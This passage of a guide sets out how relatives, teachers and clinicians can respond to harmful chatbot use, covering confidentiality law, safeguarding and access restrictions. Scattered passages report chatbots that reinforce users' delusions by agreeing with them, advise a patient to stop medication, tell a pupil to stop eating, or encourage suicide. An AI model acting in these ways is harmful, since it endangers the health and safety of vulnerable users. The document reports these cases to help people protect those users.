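The main risk is that the observer treats an unusual but harmless attachment as an illness. A widow might talk to a companion app for an hour every evening, sleep well and still go to choir practice. Her daughter may find this sad, but it isn't a sign of dependence, delusion or social withdrawal. If the daughter keeps bringing it up, her mother may stop mentioning the app, and then the daughter won't hear about it if things get worse. Child Helpline International's *Guidelines on Children's Use of AI for Seeking Help and Emotional Support* (2026) tell helpline staff to avoid shaming children about using AI, and adults can also be shamed into silence.

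It is better to ask about something that has changed. "You've missed choir three weeks running" gives the mother something she can explain, whereas "I'm worried about you and that app" invites her to defend the app. If her answer makes sense and nothing else seems wrong, the daughter should drop the subject. But if she thinks her mother may be suicidal, she should ask about it at once, even at the risk of causing offence.

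### Talking to someone who may have a delusion

After ChatGPT convinced a man named Michael of something extraordinary, his friend David told 404 Media that talking to him was like talking to a cult member. Michael spoke as if it were all obvious. Many people in David's position would argue, but there is little evidence on whether that helps.

Psychiatrists do challenge delusions. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* analysed 14 meetings with newly admitted patients. In nearly all of them, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed, explored how the belief affected the patient's life, and questioned whether it was true. Fourteen meetings are too few to show which of these helped. A psychiatrist on a ward can also see an annoyed patient again the next day, while a friend who questions a belief may lose contact with the person.

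In *Navigating dementia care*, families caring for people with dementia in Lima, Peru, said that correcting a mistaken belief often made matters worse. One carer's mother wanted to buy fish at seven in the evening. The carer walked her to the stall, and she accepted that it was closed once she saw it. A friend might similarly help a chatbot user test a claim, for example by taking his mathematical discovery to a mathematician. Some of the carers also went along with what the person believed, but that would be a mistake with the user because the chatbot is already agreeing with him.

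University of Michigan Health advises relatives to ask questions, listen and avoid judging. It explains that someone developing psychosis may feel that the world, and especially their family, is against them, and may shut people out. This advice is expert opinion, not a trial result. Relatives who wrote to the Human Line Project often described failed arguments, but families whose arguments worked had less reason to write.

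An observer can disagree honestly and still talk about other concerns. She might say, "I don't think it's alive, and I know you do. But you haven't slept since Tuesday, and I'd like us to see a doctor about that." Like Shah and Morrin's patient, the user can accept help with his sleep while keeping his belief.

### Looking

Asking may not be enough. Kahlon and colleagues note that in some reported cases the patient talked openly about using a chatbot but withheld the content of the conversations. The Danish student's psychiatrists understood how ill he had been only after reading his chat log.

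A chat log can also contain other people's secrets. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to comfort a friend after a miscarriage has recorded the friend's loss in her chat history. Even if she lets her husband read her messages, she can't consent on the friend's behalf. The log may also include what she said about her husband when she was angriest with him, which he is unlikely to read fairly.

The least intrusive way to look is to let the user choose what to show. Child Helpline International suggests that children save or screenshot messages that frighten them, so a child can show an adult one exchange and keep the rest private. But a user may pick only the replies that make the chatbot look sensible. If a clinician needs more, she and the patient can agree on which dates and subjects she will read, and she can skip passages about other people.

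Reading an adult's conversations in secret is usually wrong. It may also be illegal, depending on the country and how the reader got into the account. It can make matters worse too. If a man already believes that his wife is spying on him, catching her reading his conversations will confirm it. Even if he doesn't catch her, she can't discuss what she read without admitting that she looked.

An emergency can justify reading someone's private messages. If a man is confused and may have swallowed something dangerous, reading his latest messages to find out what he took is much like checking the bathroom cabinet. Relatives could borrow a test from *Confidentiality*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK. Before breaking a patient's confidence, a doctor must consider how serious the possible harm is, whether it can be avoided without intruding on the patient's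 privacy and, if it can't, what the minimum intrusion would be. For a relative, that might mean reading only last night's messages and telling the person afterwards.

Parents of minors have more authority to look, but a 16-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than a nine-year-old. A parent can tell the child in advance that she will read messages only if she has reason to fear for the child's safety. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, which sets standards for AI products in English schools, offers another compromise. Under these standards, products should report how long each pupil uses them and how personal or emotional the exchanges are, without revealing what the pupil wrote. The document also cites a code from the UK's data protection regulator under which children should be clearly told if they are being monitored. At home, a parent could ask to see how long the child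 spends using a chatbot without reading the messages.

A parent who follows such a rule will sometimes miss a child in danger. Adam Raine's parents saw nothing that would have justified reading his conversations. But if every parent read everything, many teenagers would switch to accounts their parents didn't know about, and the parents would learn even less.

### Telling a clinician, and what the clinician can say back

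Suppose a woman phones her husband's psychiatrist to say that he has stopped taking his tablets because a chatbot told him to. The psychiatrist can listen, ask questions and use the information in the husband's care. But if she asks whether her husband has mentioned this, the psychiatrist usually needs the husband's consent before answering, so she may feel ignored even though her call has changed his treatment.

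Some doctors used to refuse to listen to patients' relatives. According to Pulse Today, a magazine for British GPs, the General Medical Council heard about this while revising its guidance and clarified that confidentiality is not in itself a reason to refuse. A relative may know things that the patient is unable to say. Doctors should still consider whether the patient would see listening as a breach of trust, especially if the patient has asked them not to listen to that person.

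In the United States, the main rules come from HIPAA, a federal health privacy law. *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, explains how they apply to families. State laws and professional ethics may be stricter.

| Situation | UK doctors (GMC) | US clinicians (HHS) |
|---|---|---|
| A relative wants to report a concern | Should not refuse to listen on grounds of confidentiality, but may need to tell the patient what the relative said | May listen, and can sometimes withhold the relative's report from the patient if it would reveal who made it |
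| The patient agrees to sharing | May share what the patient has agreed to | May share what the relative needs to know to help with the patient's care |
| The patient is able to decide and refuses | Must respect the refusal unless the public interest outweighs it, mainly when others are at risk of death or serious harm | Must respect the refusal unless there is a serious and imminent threat to the patient or others that the relative could lessen |
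| The patient is unable to decide | May share relevant information if this is of overall benefit to the patient | May share relevant information if this is in the patient's best interests |
| The patient becomes able to decide again | Should tell the patient about any sharing he would not reasonably expect | Should let the patient agree or object to further sharing |

The two countries differ most over a patient who can make his own decisions, refuses to involve his family and is a danger only to himself. The American exception clearly covers him if the threat is serious and imminent, but the GMC's public interest exception is mainly for protecting other people.

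American and British practice also differ on whether a relative's report stays confidential. An American clinician who has promised confidentiality may be able to withhold a wife's name when her husband later reads his records, while a British doctor should warn her that the doctor may have to tell him about her report. In either country, she should ask about this before she starts talking.

Much depends on capacity, the ability to make a particular decision when it needs to be made. Under the GMC's guidance, doctors consider whether the patient can understand, retain and weigh up the relevant information, and communicate a choice. They must start by presuming that an adult has capacity, and must not assume otherwise just because of a mental illness or unusual beliefs. A man who thinks ChatGPT is conscious may therefore be quite able to decide that his sister should not see his medical information,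 but he may lack the capacity to make that decision if he thinks she is an agent of OpenAI. HHS gives temporary psychosis as an example of when a patient may be unable to agree or object.

The best time to agree on who may be told what is while the patient is well. NICE, which sets standards for health care in England, recommends in *Quality statement 4* discussing whom the person would want involved if there is concern about suicide, and when staff might have to share confidential information. A patient who has recovered from a chatbot-related delusion could have the same discussion. He might agree that staff can tell his brother if he stops taking his medication again, but not share what he has said about his marriage.

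Families may need encouragement to tell anyone. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* cites a UK study of 14 pairs of relatives, with one person in each pair having a first episode of psychosis. Guilt, fear and stigma led some families to avoid mental health services. Relatives in another study feared the social consequences if people outside the family learned of the delusion. That fear is a good reason to tell a GP, who can arrange treatment, rather than an employer or a family group chat, but it doesn't justify telling nobody.

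### What teachers must pass on

Teachers in England have less discretion than relatives. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* is statutory guidance, and all school staff must follow their school's safeguarding procedures. A one-page staff summary of the 2026 edition, published as a draft in February, tells staff to report any concern immediately to the designated safeguarding lead, who is in charge of child protection at the school. It adds that data protection does not prevent them from sharing information when a child needs protection.

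The school safeguarding guidance in force since September 2026 explicitly includes AI chatbots and companions that simulate human interaction among the risks of harmful contact online, according to *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) from SWGfL, a British online safety charity. A teacher who hears that an AI companion is telling a pupil to stop eating therefore has clear grounds for a report and doesn't need to work out whether the pupil is ill. *Key changes introduced in Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE) 2026* (2026), a summary for schools, explains that only trained professionals should try to diagnose mental health problems. Staff should notice warning signs and refer pupils on.

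A low threshold for reporting could lead staff to file many reports on pupils who merely like their chatbots. To limit this, staff should, under the guidance, share only what is relevant, with enough context for the reader to understand it. A note that says "Obsessed with AI" doesn't meet that standard. An adequate note would be "She says her chatbot told her to skip lunch, and she has eaten nothing at school since Monday."

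Parents will usually need to know. The Department for Education says in *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026) that it strengthened the guidance on engaging parents when a child is distressed, but that staff must balance this with safeguarding. Under the guidance on pupils who question their gender, for example, staff should ask the safeguarding lead what to do if involving the parents would put the child at greater risk than leaving them out. The same reasoning would protect a pupil who confides in a chatbot because her father hits her.

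University students are mostly adults, so a tutor can't simply phone their parents. Universities UK's *Suicide-safer universities* advises staff on sharing concerns with a student's trusted contacts, who don't have to be relatives.

### Stepping in

Heavy chatbot use alone is not grounds for detention. In England and Wales, Section 2 of the Mental Health Act allows hospitals to detain someone for up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment if this is necessary for the person's health or safety or to protect others. Shah and Morrin's patient was detained because he was disinhibited, was at risk of accidentally hurting himself or someone else, and lacked the capacity to consent to admission. None of these grounds depended on his use of ChatGPT.

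Restricting his access to the chatbot was a separate step. His family first limited his laptop use, and the ward then wrote "no ChatGPT" into a care plan for his devices. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered it proportionate because he lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot, which might have been reinforcing his delusions and had advised him against his medication. The restriction was also temporary and regularly reviewed. They do not explain how they assessed his capacity for this decision, which is different from deciding whether to enter hospital.

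The 19-year-old who confided in Noah wrote a safety plan with the staff treating him. He would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for brief, supervised tasks. His main support would come from an in-person group for people with social anxiety. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that the staff explored what the relationship meant to him instead of debating whether Noah was right. The staff also used four weekly 45-minute sessions to explain how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users.

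The ban and the safety plan suited different circumstances. The detained patient could not weigh up the chatbot's advice and so could not negotiate a plan, and the hospital could enforce a ban. The 19-year-old was living at home with a phone, so a ban he didn't accept would probably have failed. His plan let him keep some use of the chatbot and gave him a say in the rules, so he had less reason to hide what he was doing.

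Neither case shows that limiting the chatbot made the patient better, because both men were receiving other treatment at the time. Deleting the history under the safety plan also destroys a record that the patient or a later clinician might want. The patient could save a copy first and let someone he trusts keep it.

Allen Frances, a psychiatrist who led work on an earlier edition of the American manual of mental disorders, takes a stricter view of who should use chatbots. In the interview *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy* (Webb, 2026), he says that people with severe mental illness should not use chatbots as therapists until the chatbots are much safer. This would rule out confiding in Noah but not asking for a recipe under supervision. For most other patients, Frances prefers to bring the chatbot into treatment, with the therapist and patient together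 writing instructions that tell it what to do and avoid. This works only if the patient wants the instructions, because he can always delete them.

### Distress when the chatbot goes

Taking a chatbot away can cause distress. The evidence so far comes from interviews, such as those with Soulmate's users, and from parents such as Jane Doe. Nobody appears to have compared sudden removal with gradual reduction. Shah and Morrin do not mention any distress about the ban, but their patient was already agitated and receiving sedatives, so such distress might have been hard to recognise.

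Child Helpline International tells children who are closely attached to an AI that the idea of changing may feel scary, that they don't have to change all at once, and that they should talk to someone they trust. Cutting back gradually makes sense when a user is dependent on a chatbot, particularly if they have nobody else to talk to. It makes less sense when a chatbot is encouraging suicide or telling a manic patient to refuse treatment, because another week of conversations could do serious harm.

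In either case, the observer should explain what will stop, for how long and why, and arrange other company before the first evening without the chatbot. For a teenager, that might mean blocking the app at night but leaving her the phone so she can still reach her friends. Someone should stay in close touch for the first few days and ask her directly about suicide if she seems desperate.

### When the person recovers

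A restriction imposed because a patient lacks capacity needs his consent to continue once he regains capacity. Shah and Morrin's patient agreed to keep the limit on ChatGPT after he went home. His partner had told the staff, "we do not want him on ChatGPT", so he may have felt some pressure to agree. By the end of his treatment, he had cut down his chatbot use, apparently without stopping.

A patient can regain capacity without regaining insight or making choices that doctors like. When the same man later stayed voluntarily in a private hospital, he had poor insight at first, but the staff judged that he had the capacity to refuse olanzapine and stopped prescribing it. Families should likewise expect that a recovered user may decide to go back to a chatbot. They can object, but they can't treat the decision as proof that he is ill again.

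Relatives also have things to give back, such as passwords, devices and control of his accounts. If they copied his conversations during the crisis, they should tell him and ask what he wants done with the copies. He may want to read them with a clinician or have them deleted.

### Objections to relying on observers

Tom Insel told Connecticut Public (2026) that some people confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of being judged. If relatives and teachers start to watch for chatbot use, a gay teenager in a hostile family could lose the only place where he can speak freely.

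One reply to this objection is that observers can do most of their work without knowing what the teenager typed. A teacher can report that he has stopped eating lunch and falls asleep in class, and leave him to decide how much to explain. A weaker reply is that the privacy was never complete. Frances points out that companies store conversations, and that courts can subpoena them because they lack the legal protection given to talks with a therapist. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't address the teenager's fear of his father.

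Controlling partners and parents can also misuse proxy reports. A man who wants to discredit his wife could tell her doctor that ChatGPT is turning her against him, but a frightened, honest husband might say the same thing. Frances mentions that stored conversations can surface in custody proceedings, so a partner who copies a log may want it for a custody case and not only out of concern for her health.

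Clinicians have some protection against this. They can see the patient alone, ask whether she feels safe at home, and check the husband's claims against other evidence. Under the US rules, they can refuse to recognize someone as a patient's legal representative if they suspect abuse and judge that recognizing that person would be against the patient's interests. The GMC warns doctors against accidentally confirming or denying a relative's suspicions.

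None of this fully solves the problem, because a relative's false report can influence a doctor even if the doctor tells the relative nothing. In the British approach, the patient is told when a relative's report has affected her assessment, which at least gives her a chance to answer it. The American option is to withhold the report from the patient, which protects a relative who is afraid of her but could also protect one who is lying.

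Finally, people may avoid help if they expect a doctor to inform their family or take away their chatbot. A patient who loses access to ChatGPT after mentioning it on one ward may not mention it on the next. The GMC requires doctors to consider, before breaking a confidence, whether doing so could put the patient off treatment and whether it could damage trust in doctors generally.

Nobody has measured how many chatbot users this deters. A clinician can make patients less likely to hold back by explaining the limits of confidentiality before asking about the chatbot. She might say, "What you tell me stays with the team unless I think someone could be seriously hurt, and I'd try to talk to you first." Some patients will still say nothing. But a patient who hears this knows when the clinician might tell someone else, and he can admit to spending four hours a night with a chatbot without fearing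 that she will tell his mother.
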